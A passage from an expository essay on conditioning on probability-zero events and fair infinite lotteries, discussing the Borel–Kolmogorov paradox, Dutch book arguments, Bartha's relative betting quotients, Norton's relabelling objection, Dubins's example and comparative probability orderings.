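We could also describe the same tiles by their area, y = x². The area is less than y when the side is less than √y, which has probability (√y)² = y. The area is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with density 1. Sides of 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to areas of 1/4 and 1/16, and the ratio of their densities is now 1.

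The two densities compare different pairs of small intervals:

| Margin around each point | Sides near 1/2 | Sides near 1/4 | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in side | 0.490 to 0.510, probability 0.02 | 0.240 to 0.260, probability 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.01 in area | 0.490 to 0.510, probability 0.02 | 0.229 to 0.269, probability 0.02 | 1 |

The same margin in area allows a range of sides about twice as wide near a side of 1/4 as near a side of 1/2. Smaller margins give the same two ratios, so taking a limit doesn't decide between them, and other scales could produce any positive ratio. Whole intervals don't have this problem, because a side between 0.24 and 0.26 has probability 0.01 whether we describe the tile by its side or its area.

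The rules for combining ratios don't determine their values either. The identity, inverse and composition axioms all hold if we set R(x, x') = x/x' for all positive sides, but they also hold if we set every ratio to 1.

The same difficulty arises in software for statistical modelling. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, gives the example of a program that draws x from a bell curve centred on zero and is then given the observation x² = 4. By symmetry, x should be 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each, but the textbook formula that mixes probabilities with densities gives each value a "probability" of 2. Some systems make users add small artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model. The noise also introduces a choice of neighbourhood, because an error of 0.001 in x² is not the same as an error of 0.001 in x.

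### A random point on a globe

The best-known example is the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which Borel described in 1909 and Kolmogorov discussed in his 1933 book. A point falls at random on a sphere, and the probability that it lands in any region is that region's share of the surface area. Suppose we learn that the point lies on the Greenwich meridian, the half-circle from pole to pole at longitude 0. How likely is it to be within 30 degrees of the equator?

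We could start with a thin wedge of longitudes around the meridian, like a segment of an orange. The area of a belt around a sphere is proportional to its height along the axis. The belt within 30 degrees of the equator is half as high as the sphere, because sin 30° = 1/2, so it covers half the surface. It also covers half of every wedge, so the answer is 1/2 however thin we make the wedge.

We could instead start with a strip containing every point within some small distance of the meridian. The strip has the same width throughout, so area is proportional to length. The part within 30 degrees of the equator takes up 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees, so its probability given the strip tends to 1/3 as the strip gets thinner.

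Wedges narrow towards the poles, while strips keep the same width. At 60 degrees north, a wedge is half as wide as at the equator. If p is the point where the meridian crosses the equator and q is its point at 60 degrees north, then R(p, q) is 2 using wedges and 1 using strips.

The puzzle can arise without curvature. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) uses an example in which someone draws two numbers independently from the same bell curve centred on zero and learns that they are equal. If we treat this as learning that their difference is 0, the most likely common value is 0. If we treat it as learning that their ratio is 1, the density at 0 vanishes and the most likely values are about 0.71 and −0.71. On a graph of the two numbers, small differences form a strip along the diagonal, while ratios close to 1 form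 two wedges that meet at the origin.

*The Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox Is Your Paradox Too* (2022) argues that the puzzle also arises for physical chances, whichever theory of probability one prefers. One of its examples comes from Mark Kac and David Slepian's 1959 work on randomly fluctuating quantities. Suppose a voltage is exactly zero at noon, and we want to know how steeply it is changing. We could consider all cases where the voltage is within a small margin of zero at noon, or all cases where it crosses zero shortly before or after noon. The second method gives more weight to steep changes, because a voltage that changes quickly can be further from zero at noon and still cross within that time.

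### Conditioning on a family of events

Kolmogorov's response was that it is "inadmissible" to condition on an isolated event of probability zero. The event has to belong to a family, such as all the half-meridians, and we look for a rule that gives every member its own conditional probabilities. The rule must meet two requirements:

- Each member has probability 1 given itself, at least in well-behaved cases.
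- If we average the conditional probabilities of any event over the whole family, weighting the members by how likely they are, we get back the event's original probability.

Every longitude is equally likely, and the belt within 30 degrees of the equator has probability 1/2, so the belt's probabilities on the half-meridians must average to 1/2. A rule that gives the belt probability 1/2 on every half-meridian meets this requirement. Spreading points evenly along each half-meridian gives the belt only 1/3, because it crowds points near the poles, where the meridians converge.

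We can also cover the sphere with a different family of circles. The Greenwich meridian is half of a great circle (a circle that divides the sphere into equal halves), and the new family consists of that circle and all the circles parallel to it. These circles never meet, and points spread uniformly over the sphere are spread evenly around each of them. On the great circle, 120 of the 360 degrees lie within 30 degrees of the equator, so the probability that a point on it falls in that range is 1/3.

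Mathematicians call such a rule a conditional expectation because, in its general form, it gives the average value of some quantity for each member of the family. To get a conditional probability, we use a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The averages don't completely determine the rule. We could give the belt probability 0.9 on the Greenwich meridian and 1/2 on all the others without changing any average, because a single longitude has probability zero. The family therefore determines conditional probabilities for almost all its meridians, but not for any particular one.

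When we condition on an event of positive probability, the family it belongs to makes no difference. If we roll a die and the family includes "even", the averages require the ordinary ratio formula for "even", whatever the other members are.

### Is the paradox a mistake about the question?

Gyenis, Hofer-Szabo and Rédei (2016) argue in *Conditioning using conditional expectations* that there is no paradox. In their view, 1/2 and 1/3 are correct answers to different questions, because the conditions include the whole family and not just the circle.

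Gyenis and colleagues agree that merely describing the same circle differently shouldn't change a probability, but they deny that switching from the family of meridian circles to the family of parallel circles is just a change of description, even when the circle itself is the same. If we relabel the points of the sphere, we have to relabel the family too. All the meridian circles pass through the same two poles, whereas parallel circles never meet, so no relabelling turns one family into the other.

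They also try to explain why 1/3 seems more natural. The uniform distribution is the only one on the circle that stays the same when we rotate the circle, but rotation is a geometric notion that probabilities alone don't determine. We can match the points of a sphere with those of an interval so that all probabilities stay the same. The great circle then becomes a set of probability zero with no visible symmetry, and nothing suggests a uniform distribution on it.

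Their example of a computer program that generates random points shows how little the sphere's probabilities imply about one circle. The program might spread points evenly over the sphere in the long run, yet treat one circle unusually. We would have to examine the program to find out how it treats that circle. Gyenis and colleagues use latitude and longitude to pick out one natural rule for the individual circle from the many with the right averages, but acknowledge that this choice also goes beyond probability theory.

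This is a good defence of Kolmogorov's mathematics, but it helps less if someone learns only that the point is on the circle and doesn't know which family to use. The philosopher Michael Rescorla suggested that a person's beliefs may reasonably depend on how they think of an event, just as someone may believe different things about the morning star and the evening star without realising that both are Venus. But this comparison doesn't fit a person who knows that the Greenwich meridian belongs to both families.

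### Easwaran and Hájek on partitions

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has argued that conditional probability should depend on a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. The probability of A given B then depends on three things, A, B, and a partition that contains B.

Every great circle on the sphere is a meridian for each pair of opposite points on it. If we choose one pair as poles, the averages hold only if the distribution on almost every meridian through those poles peaks midway between them. A single distribution on a great circle cannot peak in different places for different choices of poles, so we must either let the distribution depend on the family of meridians or allow the averages to fail for some families. *Conditional Probabilities* (Easwaran 2019) describes the two main groups of theories that result from this choice. The two-place functions of the previous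 sections keep one value for each condition, so some of their averages can fail.

The case for partitions is strongest when conditional probability describes learning. Before reading a thermometer, a person can list the possible readings and plan a response to each. Those readings form the partition, so it does not have to be an arbitrary addition.

Something similar happens with ordinary events. Suppose a friend looks at a fair die and says that it shows an even number. Our conclusion should depend on whether the friend would otherwise have said "odd", or might have said "more than three" if that was also true. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, cites a related result by Dmitri Gallow that a bookmaker can exploit someone who follows the usual rule for updating if that person may become certain of either of two overlapping events. We can solve the problem with the die by conditioning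 on "the friend said even", which has positive probability. But when a measurement is exact, the event "the instrument showed this reading" also has probability zero, so we still need to consider the other readings.

Hájek, by contrast, treats conditional probability as a relation between two events that doesn't involve a partition. He asks for the probability that a random point on the Earth is in the western hemisphere, given that it is on the equator, and thinks the answer is obviously 1/2. People do seem to understand this question without choosing a family of circles.

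But Hájek's example avoids the difficulty. If we treat the equator as one of a family of parallel circles, the western half has probability 1/2. If we treat it as one of a family of meridians through two opposite points on it, the distribution has two equal peaks on opposite sides, but every half of the circle still has probability 1/2. The intuition is reliable here because the two families agree, but it doesn't help with the stretch within 30 degrees of a given point, for which they can give different probabilities.

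A stronger objection is that Kolmogorov's rules can break the principle that any possible event has probability 1 given itself. Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, names Hájek among those who reject Kolmogorov's approach for this reason. Suppose a point falls uniformly between 0 and 1, and the family consists of every set whose members can be listed in a sequence, along with the complements of those sets. Someone who learns which of these sets contain the point knows where it is, because each point forms a set in the family by itself. But all the sets have probability 0 or 1, so the averages still come out right if the person ignores what they have learned and keeps the uniform distribution. The point then has probability zero given itself. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that every rule with the right averages fails in this way at almost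 every point.

Easwaran replies that only minds far more complicated than ours could grasp such a family, so the family is irrelevant to degrees of belief. Rescorla agrees, and adds that scientific evidence normally comes from a simpler kind of family. When someone learns the value of a measured quantity, the principle can fail only on a set of values with probability zero. In the usual statistical model, which combines an unknown quantity with possible data, some rule satisfies the principle everywhere. This answers the objection for learning, but not if the aim is to explain what "given" means in every case.

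### Bets on an exact measurement

Rescorla defends Kolmogorov's approach as a way of updating beliefs. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (2018), he proved that, in a wide range of learning situations, the only updating rules that avoid a sure loss are those with the right averages.

Suppose, for example, that someone gives probability 1/2 to the point on the sphere being within 30 degrees of the equator, but plans to change this to 1/3 once they learn the point's longitude, whatever it is. They will pay 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the point is in that belt, then sell it back for about 33p after learning the longitude. They lose about 17p wherever the point is.

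They lose the same amount if they misread the longitude. Rescorla's 2023 paper extends the theorem to such mistakes, provided the bookmaker is certain of the same false reading and the person's rule preserves whatever they have become certain of. Rescorla claims only that following other rules has a cost, not that it is irrational. Earman is more sceptical about betting arguments of this kind, and about whether any existing technical device gives a satisfying account of learning something that had probability zero.

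The theorem does not require the value 1/2 on any particular meridian. Someone who plans to use 1/3 at longitude 0 and 1/2 at every other longitude still has the right averages, so no bookmaker can guarantee a profit against that person. Rescorla accepts that infinitely many rules pass this test and suggests that we may want further constraints.

### What a primitive ratio can record

The tiles show what this means for a theory that starts from ratios. Suppose one gauge shows how much a tile's side length differs from 3/8, but not which is larger, and another does the same for the tile's area and 5/32. A reading of 1/8 on the side gauge means that the side is 1/4 or 1/2. A reading of 3/32 on the area gauge means the same thing.

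For the side gauge, a small range of readings corresponds to equally wide ranges of sides around 1/4 and 1/2, so the natural ratio of 1/2 to 1/4 is 2. For the area gauge, a small range of readings corresponds to equally wide ranges of areas, so the ratio is 1. A relative probability function assigns R(1/2, 1/4) only one value, which can be 2, 1 or *, but it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

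We could keep both answers by including the gauge in each outcome, as in "side 1/2, side gauge". But if someone tosses a fair coin to choose the gauge, without looking at the tile, we can keep the coin independent of the tile only by leaving undefined how likely each gauge is given either exact side. If the two gauges were equally likely given a side of 1/4, composition would make the side gauge 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 times as likely as the area gauge given a side of 1/2, so the coin would depend on the size of the tile.

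A reason for choosing one ratio has to come from outside the function, for example from how an instrument works. Trésor and Lukashchuk propose that a modeller state a measure of distance along with the original probabilities, and use it to determine which points count as near the condition. With straight-line distance, their method gives the usual density formula for an exact observation. The method still requires a choice of distance, but the modeller can test that choice against data. In an experiment where Trésor and Lukashchuk knew the geometry of the measurement, an analysis that ignored that geometry could give badly calibrated probabilities, meaning that they did not match how often things happened.

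## A fair lottery over all the positive integers

A point can be chosen uniformly from an interval without breaking countable additivity, even though each point has probability zero. But a fair lottery with one ticket for each positive integer can't satisfy countable additivity, which requires the tickets' probabilities to add up to 1. Equal probabilities add up to either 0 or infinity, as with Hájek's shifted copies of a set.

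De Finetti used this lottery to argue against countable additivity. Any countably additive distribution puts nearly all its probability on finitely many tickets, so for some number N, the winner is at least 99% likely to be among the first N. He found it strange that a purely formal axiom should force this bias on someone who sees no difference between the tickets. He gave each ticket probability 0 and the whole lottery probability 1, and kept only finite additivity.

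Some critics reply that any real device for picking an integer would favour the small ones. Bartha answers that a person's opinions can be unbiased even if the device is biased. Suppose you pick one of two identical-looking coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. You should give heads probability 1/2, although you know that your coin is biased. Similarly, someone who doesn't know which integers a device favours may regard any two as equally likely.

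### A bet on every ticket

If your probability for each ticket is 0, you consider £0 a fair price for a slip that pays £1 if that ticket wins. A bookmaker can then take a slip for every ticket from you for free, and you lose £1 because one ticket must win. More generally, if your probabilities for the tickets add up to s, which is below 1, you sell all the slips for £s and lose £(1 − s) whichever ticket wins.

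*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) describes de Finetti's reply. Betting arguments assume that fair bets remain fair when combined. The arguments for the finite rules of probability combine at most three small bets, so the assumption is a good approximation there. De Finetti thought that extending it to infinitely many bets takes for granted what the argument is supposed to prove. He therefore counted only losses that a finite number of bets can guarantee. In this lottery, no finite number of bets can guarantee a loss, because the winning ticket may be one that none of the bets covers.

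The argument may also rule out too much. Someone who thinks a point will fall uniformly in an interval gives each point probability 0, so they would give away a slip for every point and lose £1. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, follows Brian Skyrms in assuming that people accept only bets that are strictly better than fair, so the bookmaker has to add a small bonus for each slip. In the lottery, bonuses of £1/3, £1/9, £1/27 and so on add up to 50p, and the person giving away the slips still loses 50p. But an interval has too many points to list in a sequence, and positive bonuses for all of them would add up to infinity. The revised argument therefore supports countable additivity without ruling out the uniform distribution.

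In *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle*, Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2024) see no reason why someone should have to accept infinitely many favourable bets but not infinitely many fair ones. Their objection makes Easwaran's distinction look rather ad hoc, but it helps de Finetti only if he can also justify stopping at finitely many bets.

### Bartha's relative betting quotients

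Bartha accepts the betting argument and still treats all the tickets alike. In his view, no price for a single ticket is fair. Any positive price is too high, because every other ticket would have to cost the same, and a price of 0 is too low, because the ticket might pay. A person can therefore lack a probability for a single ticket, in which case countable additivity has nothing to apply to.

They can still compare tickets, using the bets by which Bartha defines ratios. To see where those bets come from, suppose events A and B have probabilities p and q, with p positive, and let k = q/p. You buy a bet that pays £k if A happens, at its fair price of pk, and sell a bet that pays £1 if B happens, at its fair price of q. Your gains in pounds are:

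| What happens | Bet on A | Bet against B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −pk | q | 0 |
| Only A | k − pk | q | k |
| Only B | −pk | q − 1 | −1 |
| Both | k − pk | q − 1 | k − 1 |

Since pk = q, the two prices cancel, and only k remains in the last column. So even if someone has no probabilities for A and B, we can still ask whether they consider those totals fair. Bartha uses this test to define R(B, A), which he calls a relative betting quotient.

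Bartha shows that people must follow certain rules if their ratios are not to expose them to a sure loss. With E as the set of all outcomes, the rules are:

- R(B, A) is never negative.
- R(A, A) = 1 and R(∅, A) = 0 for every possible event A.
- R(A, E) is at most 1 whenever it is defined.
- If B and C are mutually exclusive and both have a ratio to A, then R(B ∪ C, A) = R(B, A) + R(C, A).
- If B and C both have a ratio to A, and R(B, A) is not 0, then R(C, B) = R(C, A)/R(B, A).

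In the lottery, any two tickets have a ratio of 1. By the addition rule, three tickets together are three times as likely as one, and by the division rule, R({1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}) = 3/2.

A single ticket, however, has no ratio to the whole lottery. Bartha derives a limited form of countable additivity. If each of infinitely many exclusive events has a ratio to A, and their union does too, the separate ratios must add up to the ratio of the union. If each ticket had a ratio to E, these equal ratios would have to add up to R(E, E) = 1, which is impossible. De Finetti's probabilities would make each ratio 0, but in Bartha's terms this means giving away the slips for nothing, which brings back the sure loss.

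We also can't get absolute probabilities by dividing the ratios in a ticket's column by their sum. Every ratio in the infinite column is 1, so the sum is infinite, as with an improper prior.

### Norton's relabelling paradox

Bartha also wants to compare infinite sets of tickets. It seems natural to give the odd tickets probability 1/2, and to give every fourth ticket, starting with 1, 5 and 9, probability 1/4. The philosopher of science John Norton pointed out to him that these judgements conflict if the numbers on the tickets are mere labels. Suppose we relabel the tickets like this:

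| New label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 17 | 11 |

Tickets 1, 5, 9, … now get the odd labels. Tickets 3, 7, 11, … get labels 2, 6, 10, …, and the old even tickets get labels 4, 8, 12, …. Every ticket gets exactly one new label. If the new labels are as good as the old ones, the winning ticket should have an odd new label with probability 1/2, but the tickets with odd new labels together had probability 1/4 before.

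Bartha replies that relabelling infinitely many things can affect their probabilities. For example, we can relabel the points between 0 and 1 by squeezing the lower half into the lower quarter and stretching the upper half over the rest. If labels made no difference, the lower half and the lower quarter would be equally likely. Nobody rejects the uniform distribution for this reason, since it depends on the distances between points. Bartha thinks the ratios in the lottery similarly depend on how the tickets are arranged.

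He therefore counts only some rearrangements as symmetries. If a symmetry turns one set into another, the second is a copy of the first, and he says the two are equally likely. The symmetries must never allow m separate copies of a set to fit inside n copies of it when m is greater than n. Allowing every relabelling would break this rule, because one relabelling turns the odd tickets into 1, 5, 9, ... and another turns them into 3, 7, 11, .... The odd tickets would then contain two separate copies of themselves, and so would be twice as likely as themselves.

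Bartha allows rearrangements of finitely many tickets, shifts of every ticket by a fixed number of places, and combinations of these. (He adds tickets for zero and the negative integers so that every shift can be reversed.) If two shifts, s and t, each produce a copy of a nonempty set C inside C, the copies must overlap. Take any ticket c in C. Since s(c) is in C, t(s(c)) is in the copy made by t. Since t(c) is in C, s(t(c)) is in the copy made by s. Two shifts have the same effect in either order, so these are the same ticket. Rearranging finitely many tickets can upset this argument for only finitely many choices of c, so it still works if C is infinite. If C is finite, each copy has as many members as C, so two separate copies can't both fit inside it.

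### Does choosing the symmetries beg the question?

Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that a preferred numbering changes the problem. In his view, labels make no difference in a lottery without favour, and a person using the new labels could object that the old numbering favours some tickets. Norton keeps this label independence and gives up even finite additivity. Every infinite set of tickets that leaves out infinitely many others then has the same chance of containing the winner, so the winning number is as likely to be a multiple of four as it is to be even.

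This makes chances a poor guide to betting. In *An Infinite Lottery Paradox* (Norton and Parker 2021), Matthew Parker points out that a bet on "even" wins whenever a bet on "multiple of four" does, and in infinitely many other cases, so at the same price "even" is the better bet. Parker prefers an order without numerical chances, in which label independence holds and a multiple of four is still less likely than an even number. But this order can't rank the even tickets against the odd ones, and Parker concludes in *Comparative Infinite Lottery Logic* (2020) that we have no well-motivated way to compare infinite sets that don't overlap.

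Norton's objection doesn't apply to part of Bartha's answer. Exchanging two tickets is the same operation however the tickets are numbered, so the ratios between single tickets, and between finite sets of them, don't depend on the labels. Bartha needs only these ratios to show that someone can treat the tickets alike without giving each one probability 0.

The ratio of 1 between even and odd tickets depends on the labels, because a shift in one numbering is usually not a shift in another. Bartha's test cannot rule out either numbering, since shifts in the new order pass it for the same reason as shifts in the old one. The old shifts give the set of tickets 1, 5, 9, ... a probability of 1/4, and the new ones give it 1/2. Bartha also asks for a "well-motivated story" about the symmetries, and for infinite sets the choice of symmetries has to rest mostly on that story.

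If the tickets stand for equal stretches of a line, they have a natural order, and moving along the line by one stretch is a natural symmetry. But some cosmologists want to know what proportion of infinitely many universes resemble ours, and those universes have no natural order. Norton quotes the cosmologist Alan Guth's warning that if we list the integers with two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, ...), the proportion of odd numbers tends to 2/3.

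### Dubins's example

De Finetti's probabilities of 0 have another cost, which the mathematician Lester Dubins pointed out to him in a letter or conversation. A number appears on a screen. You give probability 1/2 to hypothesis A, that it came from the fair lottery, and 1/2 to hypothesis B, that someone tossed a fair coin until it landed heads and counted the tosses. The number n then has probability 0 under A and 1/2ⁿ under B. If you see a 3, Bayes' rule gives

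P(A | 3) = (0 × 1/2) / (0 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/2) = 0.

The result is the same for every other number. Before looking, you consider the two hypotheses equally likely, but you know that looking will make you certain of B. You would pay 50p for a slip that pays £1 if A is true, then give it away whatever number appeared.

These probabilities violate conglomerability, the rule that an event's probability must lie within the range of its probabilities conditional on the cells of a partition. Here each number is a cell, and A has probability 0 conditional on every cell but an unconditional probability of 1/2. Countably additive probabilities always satisfy the rule for countable partitions. Without countable additivity, the rule fails for some countable partition under quite general conditions.

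Pruss (2015) gives another example. Someone draws a hundred tickets from fair lotteries of this kind, shuffles them and shows them to you one at a time. Only finitely many positive integers are smaller than the number you have just seen, so each time you are nearly certain that the next will be larger. But a hundred shuffled numbers almost never come out in ascending order.

De Finetti thought that such results seem paradoxical only until we get used to the infinite. For Dubins's example, he also suggested choosing a threshold, then betting on B if the number is no larger than the threshold and on A if it is larger. With a threshold of 10, you are right with probability 1 if A is true and with probability 1 − 1/1024 if B is true, or about 0.9995 overall. Someone who follows the conditional probabilities always bets on B and is right only half the time. Raising the threshold always improves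 the overall probability of being right, so there is no best threshold.

In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), Howson sided with de Finetti and concluded that people should not always update by conditional probability. In a later paper, he calls this a "strategy of despair" and rejects the lottery instead. He proposes that if each event in an infinite sequence has probability 1, then so does the event that they all happen. Otherwise, he argues, every premise of an argument could be certain while a conclusion that follows from them was not. In the lottery, "ticket n does not win" has probability 1 for each n, but these statements can't all be true. In Dubins's example, "if n appears, A is false" has probability 1 for each n, and together these statements imply that A is false.

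Howson's rule is weaker than countable additivity, and it does not rule out every failure of conglomerability. The number on Dubins's screen is an example, if we ignore where it came from. Each n has probability 1/2 × 1/2ⁿ, and these add up to only 1/2. The rule allows this distribution, because every non-empty set of numbers has positive probability and only the whole set has probability 1. Given that the number is 1 or 2, it is even with probability 1/3, since 1 is twice as likely as 2. The same holds for 3 or 4, 5 or 6, and every later pair. But if we give an even number probability 1/2 in the fair lottery, its overall probability is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, rather than 1/3.

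Bartha's approach avoids Dubins's conclusion because "A and 3" has no ratio to "B and 3". If it had one, we could use it to work out the ratio of a single ticket to the whole lottery, which Bartha's rules don't allow. So after seeing a 3, you can't compare A with B, although you considered them equally likely before you looked.

Countably additive probabilities can also violate conglomerability when the partition has uncountably many cells. In the earlier example, the person gave a belt of the globe probability 1/2 but planned to give it 1/3 at every longitude. Seidenfeld and colleagues use such cases against Easwaran's betting argument. If we allow bets that are called off unless a certain condition holds, they can guarantee a loss using only strictly favourable bets, even against someone whose probabilities are countably additive. Dubins's example still seems harder to accept, because each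 number on the screen has positive probability and so the ratio formula fixes the conditional probabilities. The formula doesn't fix them in the globe example, where each longitude has probability zero, so the person could have chosen 1/2 instead of 1/3.

### Could every ticket become more likely to win?

Easwaran also has an argument that does not involve bets. Suppose the organisers replace the fair lottery with the coin in Dubins's example. Ticket n then wins with probability 1/2ⁿ instead of 0, so every ticket holder has a better chance than before, although there is still only one winner. Easwaran finds this absurd and adapts a principle from Pruss to exclude it. Under this comparative principle, no probability function can give every cell of a partition a higher probability than another function does. The principle also counts against giving each ticket the same infinitesimal probability,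 because an infinitesimal is smaller than 1/2ⁿ for every n.

For numerical probabilities on ordinary collections of sets, the principle is equivalent to countable additivity. It doesn't exclude the uniform distribution on an interval, since no other distribution can give every point a positive probability. But Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if every subset of the interval must have a probability, countable additivity forces all the probability onto a sequence of points, under an assumption about how many points an interval has. Finite additivity lets us extend the uniform distribution to all subsets, while a defender of countable additivity has to leave some subsets without a probability, as in Hájek's example of shifted copies.

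The principle also conflicts with regularity. Suppose two people agree that a point will fall uniformly between 0 and 1, but one is certain that a coin landed heads and the other that it landed tails. For each number y, we put three outcomes into one cell: heads with point y, tails with point y/2, and tails with point y/2 + 1/2. The first person thinks only one outcome in each cell is possible, and the second thinks two are. If single points are equally likely and more likely than the impossible event, then every cell is more likely for the second person than for the first.

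A similar argument applies to orderings of events by likelihood. *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* (DiBella 2022) concludes that a fair lottery over the integers is no more problematic than a uniform distribution on an interval. For any point x, each subinterval from 0 to 1/n, excluding 0, contains a point as likely as x, so the subinterval is at least as likely as x. But no point belongs to all of these subintervals, so Villegas's monotone continuity would make the impossible event at least as likely as x. The standard theory accepts this because it gives both events probability 0. Bartha's rules do not allow it, since R(∅, {x}) = 0 for any possible point x.

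### Learning from a long run of evidence

Countable additivity also affects what we can learn from repeated observations. Suppose you give probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every report in an endless series will be a 1. If the hypothesis is false, the first 0 will appear at some report n, and countable additivity makes you expect it fairly early. If each n has probability 1/2ⁿ given that the hypothesis is false, then ten 1s in a row raise the probability of the hypothesis to 1024/1025. If you instead treat every n alike, giving each probability 0, then you expect ten 1s, or a million, whether or not the hypothesis is true, so seeing them leaves its probability at 1/2.

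The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects that countable additivity thereby builds in a bias towards early refutation. Bartha replies that this case lacks the lottery's symmetry. "The first 0 is report 1" describes one report, but "the first 0 is report 10" describes ten, so exchanging them is not like exchanging two tickets. Treating them alike would make sense if you knew that exactly one 0 was coming but had no idea when.

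If your probabilities are countably additive, then under suitable conditions your probability for a hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, except in a set of cases with probability zero. But this convergence does not require countable additivity. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) gives an example where it occurs even though one part of the probability function is only finitely additive. That part agrees with a countably additive probability on every event that finitely many observations can settle, and differs from it only on events that depend on the whole infinite series of observations.

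## Whether ratios and orderings agree

We can use the ratios between events to rank them, counting A as at least as likely as B whenever R(A, B) is 1 or more. If every outcome has a positive absolute probability, this rule ranks events by their absolute probabilities and satisfies de Finetti's axioms. But if some outcomes are infinitely less likely than others, the rule can violate his axiom of additivity.

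### How additivity fails

Let a be a face, b an edge and c a corner, with a infinitely more likely than b or c, and b twice as likely as c. Then R({b}, {c}) = 2, so an edge ranks above a corner. By additivity, "a face or an edge" should also rank above "a face or a corner". But if we use a as the reference outcome in Sklar's formula for events,

R({a, b}, {a, c}) = (1 + 0) / (1 + 0) = 1,

so the two events tie. If b and c instead had the small positive probabilities 2e/3 and e/3, with e = 0.01, the ratio would be about 1.003. It is above 1 for every positive e, but it tends to 1 as e shrinks to zero.

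Additivity holds in only one direction. Adding the same outcomes to two events can turn a strict ranking into a tie, but it can't reverse the ranking. Removing shared outcomes from two tied events, however, can break the tie.

The same example breaks the complement rule, which follows from additivity: A is at least as likely as B exactly when "not B" is at least as likely as "not A". Since {a, b} and {a, c} tie, their complements, {c} and {b}, should tie too, but {b} is twice as likely as {c}. Someone who used the ratio rule would be indifferent between betting on "a face or an edge" and betting on "a face or a corner", but would rather bet against the second than against the first.

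Coletti and Regoli rank A against B by comparing their probabilities given "A or B". This is the ratio rule in another notation, so their axioms can't include additivity in de Finetti's form.

### Cancelling the shared outcomes

An obvious repair is to ignore the outcomes that two events share. Let A − B be the set of outcomes that are in A but not in B. Under the difference rule, A is at least as likely as B when R(A − B, B − A) is 1 or more. To compare {a, b} with {a, c}, we drop a and find that b is twice as likely as c. Additivity now holds, because any outcomes we add to both events cancel. The complement rule holds too, because two events differ in the same outcomes as their complements.

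But the difference rule isn't transitive. Suppose x and y are equally likely and z is infinitely less likely than either:

- {x} ties with {y}, because R({x}, {y}) = 1.
- {y} ties with {x, z}, because they share nothing and R({y}, {x, z}) = 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.
- {x} ranks below {x, z}, because x cancels and leaves the impossible event against {z}.

By transitivity, the two ties would make {x} as likely as {x, z}.

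The philosopher Alexander Pruss wrote in a footnote to a 2014 paper that transitivity was "somewhat harder to prove" for this rule. Pruss (2024), in *Defining comparative probabilities in terms of conditional probabilities*, withdrew the remark after noticing that it contradicted a theorem in another of his papers. His first counterexample used a fair choice among all the integers. The even numbers from 0 upwards tie with the positive odd numbers, which tie with the positive even numbers, although the first set is the last set plus 0. He then found an example with three outcomes, like the one above.

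### Comparing class by class

When there are finitely many outcomes and all their ratios are defined, another rule satisfies every axiom. We order the possibility classes from most to least likely and calculate each event's share of the weight in each class. To compare two events, we find the first class in which their shares differ, and the event with the larger share there is more likely. If the shares are the same in every class, the events are equally likely. Someone with a lexicographic system, as Halpern describes it, would compare equal bets on the two events this way.

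| Event | Share of the top class | Share of the next class |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}: a face or an edge | 1 | 2/3 |
| {a, c}: a face or a corner | 1 | 1/3 |
| {x} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {y} | 1/2 | 0 |
| {x, z} | 1/2 | 1 |

"A face or an edge" now ranks above "a face or a corner". In the other example, {x} still ties with {y}, but both rank below {x, z}, so the ordering doesn't violate transitivity.

De Finetti's axioms hold on every finite space. Each event has a list of shares, and we compare these lists in dictionary order, which is total and transitive. The impossible event has a share of zero in every class, and any possible event has a positive share in at least one, so the order is also regular. If we add the same new outcomes to two events, we add the same numbers to both lists, so the first difference between the lists stays the same and the order of the events doesn't change.

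An ordinary probability function also fits the order. We can again weight the classes by powers of a small number e. Since there are finitely many events, we can choose e small enough that a difference in one class outweighs any differences in the classes below it. The order therefore satisfies Scott's condition, unlike the five-outcome order, which no probability function fits.

The class rule agrees with every ratio above or below 1, but it breaks some ties. For example, R({y}, {x, z}) is 1, but the rule ranks {x, z} above {y}. The resulting order is one of several that are compatible with the ratios. Suppose x, y and z have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 − e and e. As e shrinks to 0, their ratios tend to the same values as before, but for every positive e, {x} is more likely than {y} and exactly as likely as {y, z}. Under the class rule, {x} ties with {y} and ranks below {y, z}. The class rule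 is still a natural choice because it treats x and y alike.

### Adding or removing one point

In *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, Pruss proves that no similar method works on every infinite space. The result also applies to ratios between events, since they carry the same information as primitive conditional probabilities. The preprint is dated 17 July 2025, and the final version is due to appear in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

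Pruss considers a spinner that stops at a random angle, with no direction favoured. It seems 1.6 times as likely to stop at a multiple of 5 degrees as at a multiple of 8 degrees, because a circle has 72 multiples of 5 and 45 multiples of 8. Both events have absolute probability zero, as does the contradiction 0 = 1. We can recover the ratio from conditional probabilities. The two sets share the nine multiples of 40 degrees, so together they contain 108 points. Given that the spinner stops at one of these points, a multiple of 5 has probability 72/108 and a multiple of 8 has probability 45/108.

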